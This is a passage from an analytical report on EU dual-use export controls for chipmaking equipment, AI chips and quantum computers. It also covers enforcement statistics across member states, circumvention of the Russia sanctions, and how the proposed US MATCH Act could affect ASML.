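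The list also covers boards with large field-programmable chips, whose circuits the user can rearrange after purchase. The limit applies to the total number of inputs to the chips' lookup tables, the small blocks of memory that determine what the circuits do. In the Commission's example, a board with two chips, each containing 150,000 six-input tables, has 1.8 million inputs, which is exactly the threshold.

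### What the listed machines do in a factory

Most of the chipmaking machines are in entry 3B501. The table roughly follows the order of production and covers the main items in the 500-series.

| Task | Equipment that needs a licence | Listed in |
|---|---|---|
| Growing crystal layers | Machines that clean a wafer and then grow silicon or silicon-germanium on it below 685°C | 2025 |
| Making EUV masks | Equipment that deposits the mask's mirror layers or inspects masks for defects | 2026 |
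| Using EUV masks | The masks themselves, and the pellicles that keep dust off them | 2025 |
| Preparing wafers for EUV | Equipment that applies, bakes or develops the light-sensitive coating | 2026 |
| Printing the pattern | EUV machines and the more accurate immersion DUV machines | 2025 |
| Correcting the pattern | Equipment that trims EUV-printed shapes with angled beams | 2026 |
| Etching | Highly selective silicon-germanium etchers, and precise etchers for vertical cuts | 2025 |
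| Depositing metals and insulators | Equipment for tungsten, cobalt, ruthenium and certain other materials | 2025 |
| Depositing metals one atomic layer at a time | Further equipment for molybdenum and ruthenium | 2026 |
| Cleaning | Two types of machine that clean one wafer at a time | 2026 |

Several of these entries correspond to steps in making one product, the gate-all-around transistor, which the leading chipmakers have been adopting since 2022. A transistor's gate turns the current on and off. In the new design the gate surrounds the silicon instead of touching it on three sides, so less current leaks when the transistor is off.

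To build one, the factory first grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium at a relatively low temperature, because heat would make the layers mix. It then removes the silicon-germanium, which leaves thin sheets of silicon hanging between their supports. This step uses the kind of selective etcher that Germany and Finland had already listed, and the EU entry keeps their selectivity limit of 100 to 1. Finally, the factory coats every side of the sheets with the gate metals using atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time and can reach the narrow gaps between the sheets. The 2025 list covers machines that do this with titanium aluminium carbide, which helps set the voltage at which the transistor turns on.

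Annex I also covers certain software for designing chips with these transistors and the know-how for making them, including recipes for individual manufacturing steps. Otherwise, a company could email instructions for making the chips on someone else's machines without exporting any of its own.

The other deposition entries mostly concern the metal wiring inside chips. Copper, the usual material, conducts badly in very narrow wires. It also needs a lining to stop it from leaking into the surrounding insulator, and that lining takes up a larger share of the space as wires get narrower. Manufacturers have therefore turned to cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum for the smallest connections. The 2026 additions for molybdenum and ruthenium cover only machines that meet specified process conditions, according to the National Law Review.

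Etchers for vertical cuts are controlled only if they have pulsed radio-frequency power, valves that change the gas in less than 0.3 seconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately heated or cooled zones. Together, these features let a machine cut deep, narrow holes of the same shape across the whole wafer. Memory chip makers need such holes as much as processor makers do.

The 2026 EUV additions extend beyond the lithography machine to equipment used with it, including machines that inspect masks and tools that trim patterns with angled beams. An EUV mask is a mirror made of dozens of alternating layers, and a tiny bump beneath them can spoil every chip printed with it. Inspection machines find such defects before the mask is used. The angled-beam tools can lengthen a printed shape in one direction, which sometimes avoids the need for a second EUV exposure.

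Japanese and American companies make most of the equipment for coating, mask inspection and wafer cleaning, so these entries will produce fewer European licence applications than one might expect from the list. The deposition entries matter more, especially for ASM International in the Netherlands. The other entries mainly prevent re-exports through the EU of machines that Japan or the United States would have controlled.

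Entry 3B503 covers scanning electron microscopes that can photograph a chip in enough detail to recover its design. The operator removes the chip's layers one at a time and takes thousands of overlapping pictures. Software, which is also on the list, then reconstructs the circuit from them. Like Finland's list, the entry exempts microscopes that accept standard wafer carriers, because factories use those to check their own production.

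### Which immersion machines only the Dutch list covers

EU entry 3B501.f adopted the Dutch formula for immersion DUV machines, but only with the 1.50-nanometre overlay limit, so the NXT:1970i and 1980i remain only on the Dutch national list. Throughput upgrades are also only on the Dutch list, as is software that corrects DUV masks, because the corresponding EU software entry covers only EUV masks.

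This makes little difference to new machines, because ASML exports them from the Netherlands, but it could matter for used ones. If a chip factory in Germany sold an NXT:1980i to a buyer in Malaysia, only the German authority could intervene. The buyer would still want ASML's help to install the machine, so the Dutch government would have some practical influence over the sale, but no right to decide it.

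EUV machines appear twice in Annex I, in the old consensus entry 3B001.f and in the new 3B501.f, with the same wavelength limit. So if a court annulled the 500-series because the regimes had never agreed to it, EUV machines would still need a licence everywhere in the EU, but the more advanced immersion machines would lose their EU-wide control.

### Quantum computers

Entry 4A506 has eight thresholds for quantum computers, as do the German and Finnish lists. Computers with more qubits (the units that hold quantum information) need a licence even at higher error rates. For example, a computer with 150 qubits needs one if its operations on pairs of qubits go wrong at most once in 1,000 times, while the limit for one with 800 qubits is once in 200.

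The count refers to physical qubits, before error correction, and the computer must be able to link any two of them. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which search for the best solution to certain problems but cannot run arbitrary quantum programs. Related entries cover refrigeration systems, chips that work near absolute zero and the equipment to test them, and unusually pure silicon and germanium.

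The only control the EU narrowed in 2026 was Category 4's general technology entry, which no longer covers information on developing, producing or using a complete quantum computer. Researchers can therefore discuss a machine's overall design more freely with foreign colleagues. Know-how for developing or producing a quantum computer's most sensitive parts, the qubit devices and the components that control and measure them, still needs a licence.

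### High-bandwidth memory, AI models and rented computing

High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor, so an AI chip can read data from it far faster than from ordinary memory. Neither 3A501 nor the computer entries in the 2025 text cover it as a separate product, and it is not among the 2026 additions described by the National Law Review. An exporter therefore needs a licence for an H100 with its memory attached but not for the same memory on its own. The United States has controlled separate stacks since December 2024. The gap in the EU rules has limited effect for now, because two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory and none of them depends on European factories for it. However, a European trader could still re-export it without an EU licence.

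The list does not cover the weights of general-purpose AI models either. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Category 4 covers software specially designed to develop or produce controlled computers, and know-how for building or using them, but a chatbot's weights are neither. A model specially designed to create or deliver software for breaking into computers might fall under an older entry on "intrusion software". Most such controls would not apply to openly published models anyway, because Annex I generally exempts software in the public domain. The United States adopted a control on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models in January 2025, but a new administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

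No entry in Annex I covers ordinary computing time rented remotely. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in a Swedish data centre, uploads its data, trains a model and downloads the result, nobody has exported the chips, because they never leave Sweden. Giving someone abroad electronic access to controlled software or technology does count as an export, but ordinary computing time is neither software nor technology. If the Swedish operator also gave the customer access to controlled chip-design software, it would need a licence for the software.

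The rules on technical assistance could also apply in unusual cases. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) warns companies that certain kinds of remote technical assistance may need a licence. The Dual-Use Regulation restricts technical assistance connected with listed items when it may serve a weapons programme or one of the military uses in Article 4. Its definition of technical assistance includes "any other technical service", so a government could argue that renting out controlled chips to a weapons designer counts. That argument would be much harder to make if the customer were a commercial AI company with no provable military connections.

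Under this distinction, a seller needs an export licence to send the Chinese company one H100 in Shenzhen, but the company can use 1,000 of them in Sweden without any EU export licence. One argument for allowing this is that the operator can cut off a customer at any time, whereas no government can recall an exported chip. But that safeguard only works if the operator knows who the customer is and what it is computing, and Annex I does not require the operator to find out.

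### What listing means for each destination

EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* confirms that EU001, the standing permission for exports to close partners, covers the emerging-technology entries added in 2025. It should also cover the latest additions, because the 2026 act replaced Annex I, and EU001 and its exclusions are in Annex II. If so, a German company could send a server with L4 cards to a customer in Canada without waiting for a licence decision.

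Exporting the same server to a customer in South Korea, Taiwan or China normally requires an individual or global licence. The requirement is the same for all three destinations, but officials assess the risk of each differently, and a licence for a hospital in Seoul is easier to justify than one for a supplier to the Chinese army. EU sanctions ban such exports to Russia. The American chip rules generally require no licence for sales to South Korean or Taiwanese companies in their home countries, so a European distributor can face more paperwork than an American one when both supply the same Nvidia card to the same customer in Seoul.

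Taiwan also matters because a European company that designs its own data-centre chip will probably ask TSMC to manufacture it, which means sending the design files to Taiwan. If the chip falls within either band, those files are technology for producing a listed item, and the company needs a licence to send them. The finished chips can then go directly from Taiwan to customers in Asia without entering the EU or needing a second EU export licence. In such cases, the licence decision on the design files is the EU's main chance to ask who will use the chips.

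The final list took effect a day after publication, although the Commission had released a preliminary version two months earlier. In *Check your material master* (2026), AEB, which makes export control software, advises companies to check their product records against the new entries. For the lower chip band, that means finding the area of each die, which datasheets often omit. A distributor that cannot calculate the density itself has to rely on the manufacturer's classification, even though the distributor is the one that needs the licence.

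## How well are the controls enforced across 27 countries?

The Commission updates the EU list, but each member state enforces it with its own licensing officers, customs service and courts. Governments report to the Commission, which publishes EU totals once a year. In 2024, member states refused few licences and recorded more violations than the year before. The totals contain little about chips, so the best evidence on enforcement comes from the sanctions against Russia, where investigators can take missiles apart and look for European components.

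### Licences, refusals and penalties in 2024

Member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). That total includes both sales that officials examined individually and sales that exporters made under standing permissions.

| Kind of licence | Licences or notifications | Value | Does the Commission break the value down by item and destination? |
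|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 18,549 | €24 billion | Yes |
| Global | About 2,100 at most | €36.5 billion | No, only the number of licences |
| EU general | 89,388 | €9 billion | Yes |
| National general | 23,406 | €1 billion | Yes |

The number of global licences is the total of 133,470 minus the other three kinds. A global licence was therefore worth at least €17 million on average, compared with €1.3 million for an individual one. Data on general licences are reported voluntarily and do not cover all 27 countries.

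Authorities refused 487 applications worth €0.2 billion, fewer than in 2023. They granted about 38 individual licences for each refusal. Companies that expect a refusal may never apply, so this ratio does not prove that officials are lenient.

The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls, an average of about 15 per country. Authorities, including customs, carried out 1,353 compliance audits, in which inspectors check an exporter's records and procedures. EU general licences alone had over 12,000 users. Auditing only those exporters, once each, would have taken about nine years at that rate.

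Recorded infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. The increase could mean that exporters broke the rules more often, that authorities caught more of them, or that governments reported more fully. Dividing penalties by infringements does not give a conviction rate, since a penalty may be for an offence from an earlier year. The Commission does not separate paperwork errors from deliberate smuggling or give the size of the fines.

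### What the figures leave out about chips

Semiconductor equipment made up 9% of the value of individual and general licences in 2024, and China was the destination for 25%. The Commission reports items and destinations separately, so these figures do not show how much chip equipment went to China. Most of the equipment probably went to close partners, because general licences covered €3.2 billion of it and the United States alone received 55% of all exports under such licences. The published percentages imply that individual licences covered only about €0.6 billion of chip equipment. Across all items, China accounted for €9.6 billion, or 36%, of the value of individual licences.

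Global licences are the largest gap in the data, because they make up almost half of the authorised value and suit regular exporters of chipmaking machines. One licence can cover several products and countries, and often states only an estimated or open-ended value. The Commission therefore counts how many of them mention an item or a destination, but does not report the value of each.

National lists complicate the figures further. In 2024 the advanced immersion DUV machines were on the Dutch list but not in Annex I. The Commission counts licences under national lists as individual licences. If ASML had such licences, the Dutch may therefore have reported them under "other/non-listed items", a category worth €3.2 billion, instead of under chip equipment.

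Dutch publications do not fill this gap. The Netherlands has a public database of dual-use exports, but the government left out licences for ASML's DUV machines to China, according to Tweakers' *Reuters: Nederland maakte ASML-exports naar China niet bekend*. The Foreign Ministry argued that readers could easily identify the company from such entries and learn commercially sensitive information. ASML shipped at least €6.5 billion of equipment to China in the first nine months of 2024, but that figure includes machines that needed no licence.

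The 2024 figures also predate the 500-series. In most member states, a company could export an H100 that year without a licence unless the authorities intervened, so the sale would not appear in the data. The Commission took until June 2026 to publish the figures for 2024. At that pace, the figures for 2026, the first full year with AI chips on the EU list, will come out in mid-2028. The Commission wants governments to supply better data sooner (Yang 2026, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input*).

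### How the authorities share information

When an authority refuses a licence, it records the refusal in the Dual-Use electronic System (DUeS), a secure network that connects the member states and the Commission. Other authorities can then find the refusal before they decide on an essentially identical sale. This helps against a buyer who tries again in another member state, but it is less useful if the second application names a different buyer, and useless if nobody applied for a licence.

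Governments share refusals of ordinary dual-use exports but do not have to share approvals. The European Commission noted in the White Paper that they have shared both for the few exports to Russia that sanctions still allow. Sharing approvals lets an official see when another country has approved a sale that looks suspicious, and ask why.

DUeS has also gained two functions for national control lists. Governments can use one to notify the Commission that they require a licence on the basis of another country's list, and the other to exchange information voluntarily with each other. If they do, the Dutch government could find out which countries apply its order on chipmaking machines, but exporters still could not, because they have no access to DUeS.

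The Enforcement Coordination Mechanism is a forum for licensing authorities, customs and other enforcement agencies. It met six times in 2024. In a 2024 commentary, SIPRI proposed that a new political forum could "breathe new life" into this work and direct it towards the restrictions on Russia. The mechanism has no investigators, so prosecutors still have to ask other countries for evidence held there.

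Customs officers face the more basic problem of establishing whether a licence from another member state is genuine and covers the goods in front of them. The Commission's eLicensing platform addresses this by linking licensing and customs systems. An exporter applies online, the authority issues an electronic licence, and the customs system retrieves it when the exporter declares the goods. The link has worked since December 2022, but in 2024 only Latvia, Romania, Italy, Slovenia and the Belgian region of Wallonia used the platform. Romania's customs service joined the link in April 2024.

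Nineteen member states reported using electronic licensing of some kind, so most of them must have their own systems. The Commission is building a "bridge" to connect these systems to customs through eLicensing, and Finland tested it in 2024. Electronic checks should catch forged or expired licences. They do not help when an exporter declares a controlled chip as an uncontrolled one, because customs has no reason to look for a licence. An officer has to notice the false description, and cannot tell a chip's TPP by looking at it.

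### Staff, penalties and proof

The Commission does not publish how the 415 staff are distributed among the member states, but SIPRI found that both the political will and the technical capacity to enforce the controls were uneven. Mihails Kozlovs, a Latvian member of the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reached the same conclusion about customs checks on sanctioned goods. In an interview in bb.lv's *Латвия останавливает запрещенные грузы, а другие страны ЕС их пропускают* (2026), he attributed the differences to governments' priorities, saying that some give their customs services enough staff, equipment and money for these checks and others do not.

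For chips, expertise matters as much as the number of staff. An official assessing an application for an etching machine needs to understand pulsed power and gas valves, and few of the 27 countries receive enough such applications to justify a specialist. Only four member states reported using tools that help classify items.

Penalties also differ between member states. The Commission's *List of the measures taken by the Member States*, which predates the 2021 Regulation, gives Belgium's maximum fine as twice the value of the goods and Bulgaria's as 500,000 leva (about €256,000). If those maximums still applied, an illegal €10 million shipment of AI servers could bring a fine of €20 million in Belgium but less than 3% of the shipment's value in Bulgaria. In a 2013 paper for SIPRI, Sibylle Bauer wrote that consistent penalties were not feasible under EU law at the time and might not be desirable.

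Since then, the EU has harmonised part of this law. Directive 2024/1226 sets common rules on sanctions crimes, but it does not cover unlicensed exports to countries that are not under sanctions. Under the Danish penalties listed by Global Sanctions, for example, a company manager who deliberately sends an H100 server to China without a licence faces up to two years in prison. If the server goes to Russia, the maximum is five years, or eight in aggravated cases.

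A Dutch case shows how weak a financial penalty can be as a deterrent. A company had supplied goods and services for the bridge that connects Russia to occupied Crimea, in breach of EU sanctions. According to Duane Morris' *Netherlands – two sanctions judgments* (2025), the court deducted certain costs from its revenue of €2.71 million and confiscated the remaining €1.01 million, on top of a fine of €120,000. The company therefore lost its profit and €120,000 more. If a company considered only these sums, breaking the law would pay on average unless it expected to be caught about nine times in ten:

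1.01 ÷ (1.01 + 0.12) ≈ 0.89

Real companies also have to consider legal fees, lost customers and the possible imprisonment of their managers.

Violations of catch-all controls are harder to prove than violations involving listed items. A prosecutor can show that an exporter shipped a listed chip without a licence by producing the chip's specifications and the customs declaration. For an unlisted item, the case depends on what the authorities had told the exporter or what the exporter knew about how the item would be used. Where a member state applies Article 4(3), the prosecutor only has to prove that the exporter had grounds for suspicion, rather than knowledge. Elsewhere, an exporter who asked no questions has a better defence. An older SIPRI study named catch-all controls among the main difficulties in enforcement and found that many member states had little experience of investigating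 or prosecuting any export control offences.

Differences in procedure make it even harder to pursue networks that operate in several countries. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors cooperate, reported in 2025 that these differences frequently hamper cross-border cases, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. PubAffairs Bruxelles also judges that the harmonised criminal law has had very little practical effect so far. National enforcement activity is increasing, however. A&O Shearman's *EU sanctions enforcement is on the rise* describes a significant increase in coordinated raids in Spain since mid-2024 and gives the example of an investigation into a Spanish company, managed by Russian nationals, that exported sanctioned goods to Russia.

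### The engineer who sent chip files to Russia

Customs cannot stop technology that leaves by email or in an employee's memory. On 10 July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with a person in Russia. The engineer had worked for ASML and NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) lists his two offences as computer intrusion and illegally providing technical assistance to Russia.

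The engineer took files from both employers' computer systems and sent them through messaging apps and online storage between January 2023 and August 2024. The files included information on setting up a chip production line. The court acquitted the engineer of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks and of receiving payment, and it reduced the sentence because there was no evidence of payment. The court rejected the argument that the files were out of date, reasoning that old information can still be very valuable to a country with much less knowledge.

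Yvo Amar, a lawyer quoted in WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025), said this was the first Dutch case about the digital export of technical assistance. The authorities learned of the transfers only because the two companies discovered the intrusion and reported it. Amar said such violations are extremely difficult for authorities to trace, and that employers increasingly report them, partly because reporting makes them less likely to be prosecuted themselves. Detection therefore depends heavily on a company's own computer security. ASML can afford to monitor its systems closely, but a small supplier or a university laboratory may never notice an intrusion.

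Prosecutors relied on sanctions law, although Amar thought they could also have used export control law. If the files had gone to China, prosecutors would probably have had to show that the files contained listed technology, or that the engineer's help served one of the military uses in the Dual-Use Regulation. In other cases there may be no files to find. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build China's prototype EUV machine, and a licence requirement is a weak safeguard against people using what they remember when they change jobs.

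Physical shipments leave more evidence. In May 2025, the Court of Appeal in The Hague sentenced a company's de facto manager to 18 months in prison for exporting dual-use electronics and other goods to Russian companies, mainly through a third country. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* reports that the court held the manager criminally liable for setting up and carrying out the scheme.

### How the EU list feeds the ban on exports to Russia

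The Russia sanctions regulation, adopted in 2014 and greatly expanded since February 2022, defines dual-use goods as those listed in Annex I. Any item added to Annex I therefore falls under the ban on exports to Russia immediately, without a separate Council decision.

The sanctions regulation also has its own list of "advanced technology" items, Annex VII, for goods that fall short of the Annex I thresholds but are still useful to Russia's armed forces. The European Commission notes that part of Annex VII is structured like Annex I, and that authorities handle the remaining exceptions under the Dual-Use Regulation's procedures. The EU has repeatedly extended Annex VII after studying parts from the battlefield. Twelve non-EU governments in a coalition with the 27 member states have introduced substantially similar controls.

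Russia is a demanding test of enforcement because a country at war will pay high prices for components, and the parts it needs for drones and missiles are mostly ordinary electronics that distributors sell worldwide. But the rule for exporters is simpler to apply than case-by-case licensing, because officials rarely have to weigh the merits of a sale. Governments have also devoted unusual attention to enforcing it.

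### European parts in Russian weapons

The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation*, published on 10 November 2026, covers the period from February 2022 to the end of 2025. Trade in goods between the EU and Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025. Kozlovs said in stol.it's *EU-Rechnungshof kritisiert Umsetzung der Russland-Sanktionen* that direct exports of the goods that matter most to Russia's army have almost stopped since 2023.

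Western components still reach Russian weapons by other routes. Of 202 components found in Russian drones and missiles, only eight (4%) had come directly from the EU, but 145 (72%) came from Western supply chains, according to LB.ua's *Європейська аудиторська палата рекомендувала Єврокомісії посилити боротьбу з обходом санкцій проти РФ* (2026). The sample is small and consists of what investigators happened to recover. A recently built missile can contain chips that Russia stockpiled before the ban, so the figures do not show how many parts crossed a border illegally or when.

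Trade statistics support the finding that goods travel through third countries. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* reports that EU exports of certain high-priority goods to countries such as Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey rose along with those countries' exports of the same goods to Russia and Belarus. For example, Kazakhstan imported almost no ball bearings before the invasion, but in 2025 it imported €58 million worth and sent €34 million worth on to Russia and Belarus. A study by the ifo Institute, a German economic research body, identified China, Hong Kong and "a handful of other countries" as routes for indirect exports, according to Eunews (2026).

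Some of the goods never pass through the EU. According to data from the Kyiv School of Economics, subsidiaries of Western companies produced 44% of the goods that non-sanctioning countries exported to Russia. The figure presumably covers only goods with military uses. If a European company's factory in Asia makes a chip and a local distributor sells it on, the chip never passes through European customs, so better enforcement at EU borders would not stop it.

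The ban has still had an effect. The auditors found that Russia pays more for dual-use products that it obtains from outside the EU. A higher price rarely stops an army from buying cheap chips in large numbers. It would matter more for AI chips, because each costs tens of thousands of euros and a data centre needs thousands of them. Thousands of AI chips are also harder to hide than a box of microcontrollers, and the buyer may want the manufacturer's support. The failures to keep chips out of Russian drones are therefore weak evidence that a lithography machine could be diverted. They are somewhat stronger evidence that AI chips could be, since traders can resell those without the manufacturer's help.

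### One cargo, two customs services

The auditors also documented a case in which two member states treated the same goods differently. Italian authorities, reportedly on humanitarian grounds, cleared a cargo for Russia that contained sanctioned goods. Polish customs stopped it at the EU's border, and it went back to Italy. Italian authorities cleared it again, and it left for Russia by sea from an Italian port.

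This resembles the forum shopping that the Commission feared from differing national lists, except that both countries were applying the same EU ban. Sanctions contain humanitarian exceptions, so the Italian decision may have been lawful. But the exporter did not have to persuade the Polish authorities that an exception applied, because it could export through another member state. Kozlovs blamed part of the inconsistency on phrases in the sanctions rules such as "strictly necessary" and "best efforts", which customs services can interpret differently.

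National totals vary widely. Latvia reported about 2,100 cases in 2024 alone, while Bulgaria has reported no violation involving EU exports since 2022, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russland-Sanktionen*. Some difference is expected, because Latvia borders Russia and Belarus and Bulgaria borders neither. Bulgaria's total of zero over several years is harder to explain by geography, since it borders Turkey, one of the countries through which the auditors suspect that goods reach Russia. Latvian customs prevented another 298 possible violations in the third quarter of 2026, according to bb.lv.

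Stricter checks in one country can also move the trade to another. Member states are supposed to counter this by entering suspicious shipments in a shared customs risk system, but the auditors found they use such systems unevenly. Anonymous tips have helped little. The Commission passed on only 10% of 2,600 whistleblower reports to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service, and the authorities do not have to report what they did with them.

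The auditors examined the Commission and visited five member states, but they had no power to audit national customs offices directly. They could not estimate how much trade the sanctions would have stopped if every country had applied them fully. They also did not examine how well governments enforce licence requirements for exports to other countries, such as those for chips going to China.

### What the EU changed

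The EU first responded to diversion by listing individual companies in third countries and restricting what Europeans could sell them. According to LB.ua, another company appears as soon as the EU lists one. Listing can also hurt European industry. When the EU listed the Chinese chipmaker Yangjie, it had to give European companies time to change suppliers, mainly to help carmakers. eusanctions expects the full restrictions to apply from 31 December 2026 for existing contracts and from 15 March 2027 for purchases of critical components (*June 2026*, 2026).

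The EU also placed more responsibility on exporters. Since March 2024, companies selling certain sensitive goods to most countries outside a group of partners have had to include a contract term that forbids re-export to Russia. The term gives exporters a reason to ask questions and a right to sue, but they can enforce it only if they find out that the buyer broke it. In September 2024, the Commission and the G7 governments published guidance to help companies recognise evasion.

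In 2026, the EU first used a stronger measure, its anti-circumvention tool, which dates from June 2023 and allows it to ban exports of particular goods to an entire country that it suspects of passing them on to Russia. Defence24's *EU's 20th sanctions round targets crypto, shadow fleet and third-country loopholes* reports that the 20th sanctions package activated the tool. A ban on a whole country is harder to avoid than a ban on one company, because a new company there cannot take over the orders. It also penalises honest buyers and damages relations with the country's government, which helps to explain why the EU waited almost three years to use the tool.

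The Commission is also creating an EU sanctions office to provide faster guidance and economic and technical analysis, according to krone.at's *Kritik an Umsetzung der Russland-Sanktionen*. The auditors want the Commission to go further by examining in depth how each member state applies the sanctions and giving governments stronger incentives to use the shared systems. The Commission accepted some of the recommendations fully or in part, with deadlines in 2027, but objected that the auditors had concentrated on customs when sanctions cover much more.

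### After the goods arrive

Outside the Russia sanctions, EU controls apply mainly when goods are exported. The licensing authority can ask for an end-use statement and attach conditions to a licence, but those conditions bind the exporter, not the next buyer. EU law does not generally require a foreign owner to get permission before reselling a European product, whereas US law often does for American products. Member states discussed the re-export of EU goods in the Dual-Use Coordination Group in 2024.

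National authorities can visit an exporter's offices when their law allows it, but they need the host country's consent to inspect a buyer abroad. The European Commission reports the number of audits, infringements and penalties, but not the number of checks on delivered goods. Some governments may carry out such checks without publishing them. If they do, outsiders cannot judge how often they find the goods at the location given in the end-use statement.

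ASML's engineers regularly visit the factories that use its machines, so they can do the checks that officials cannot. There is no comparable arrangement for a server with eight H100s that a German distributor exports under licence to a data centre in Malaysia. The buyer can install the server without help and later sell it or rent it out. If it is moved to another country a year later, the German authority will probably find out only if the buyer, the manufacturer or a foreign intelligence service reports the move.

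## How do American and Chinese measures constrain the EU?

A Dutch export licence makes a sale legal only under Dutch and EU law. The United States can require a second licence for an ASML chipmaking machine because ASML builds it with American technology. A bill close to passing in Congress would lead Washington to refuse most of those licences. China can respond to European restrictions by withholding minerals and cheap chips that European factories cannot quickly replace. The EU has two laws for resisting foreign pressure, but both would be slow or costly to use in a dispute over chipmaking machines.

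### The foreign direct product rule

The American rule of October 2023 on older ASML machines depends on the American parts inside a product, but the foreign direct product rule can cover goods with no American parts. It applies when a foreign company makes something directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment came from such technology. Each version of the rule specifies the products it covers and the destinations or customers that bring them under American control.

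Huawei was the first major target, in 2020. Its engineers designed phone processors in China, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. Because TSMC's factories relied on American machines, TSMC needed an American licence to deliver the chips. It stopped supplying Huawei that September.

In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. A machine can now fall under the rule if it contains a single chip made with American tools, which almost every chip factory uses. The US government exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but it could withdraw the exemption.

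The United States can punish a Dutch company even though it has no authority in the Netherlands. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the US government could fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Losing the light sources from its San Diego plant would disrupt ASML's deliveries to customers worldwide. *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, from the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant, explains that the American rule does not override Dutch law. ASML has to satisfy both governments, so in practice it must follow the stricter rules.

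### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would require the US government to use this power against allies that do not adopt equivalent controls. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026.

American officials would first list the equipment that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese factories that matter most. They would then negotiate with the countries that supply the equipment. If an ally had not adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American ones on that ally's exports. It could lift them if the ally later adopted its own, much as the Dutch regained authority over two ASML models in September 2024.

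The first draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), gave allies a 150-day deadline. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to approve a version with a longer deadline. The table compares that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

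| Provision | House committee version | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Immersion DUV machines | Covered through entries on the American control list | All covered by name |
| Chinese chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, through a reference to an earlier law | The same three, plus Huawei and Hua Hong by name |
| Export licences that allies must require | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
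| Servicing of machines in the listed factories | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| Before acting against an ally | Officials report that its controls fall short | Officials must also certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security |
| Expiry | After five years | No expiry date |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. A policy of denial allows almost no exceptions. The House version is unclear about servicing. One clause requires only a licence, but another requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which would mean a presumption of denial.

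The Act would change how ASML's licence applications are decided more than which immersion machines need a licence. The Dutch already require a licence for these machines, including the 1970i and 1980i, but they can approve a sale to a Chinese factory that makes chips for cars. Under the Act, they would have to refuse nearly all such sales or let Washington block them. For the listed chipmakers, the restrictions would also cover simpler DUV machines and spare parts.

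Both versions exempt foreign-owned factories that already operate in China, such as Samsung's, from the countrywide controls. But both also cover equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern", a term that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United States restricts exports of practically all chipmaking equipment to those three countries, so a literal reading would ban sales of even ASML's oldest machines to China, although the sponsors probably did not intend that.

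The Senate bill also covers factories of any company that has a joint venture, technology transfer or collaboration agreement with a listed chipmaker. STMicroelectronics, a large French-Italian chipmaker, has arranged for Hua Hong to make some of its microcontrollers in China. On a literal reading, STMicroelectronics' own factories, including those in Europe, could therefore count as restricted.

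### Where the bill stands

On 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for decades. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

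Negotiators softened the rules on servicing: ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines, but the law would no longer ban such work outright. The Dutch government rejected this concession on 4 December, according to *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* on TradingCenter.it, an Italian investor site relaying Bloomberg. Replacing the ban with a licence requirement would help ASML little if officials refused most applications, and nobody had published how they would decide.

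The deadline in the final version was also unclear. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies have eight months, which matches the House's 240 days, while other press reports still cite the Senate's 150 days. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, 150 days would end on 19 May 2027 and 240 days on 17 August.

European governments had hoped President Trump would stop the bill. When Brussels complained, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian report based on Politico. Senator Pete Ricketts, the lead sponsor, refused to change the bill to protect European industry. Republicans also had reason to hurry because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the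 mandate to lock in export controls* points out. Leading Democrats support the bill too, so delaying it until the new Congress would probably not have protected ASML.

### What it could cost ASML

ASML does not appear to have published its own estimate of the cost. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. That is nearly all the sales ASML expects in China in 2026, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. ASML could keep some sales to foreign-owned factories in China and, while demand from AI data centres lasts, sell some of the blocked machines elsewhere.

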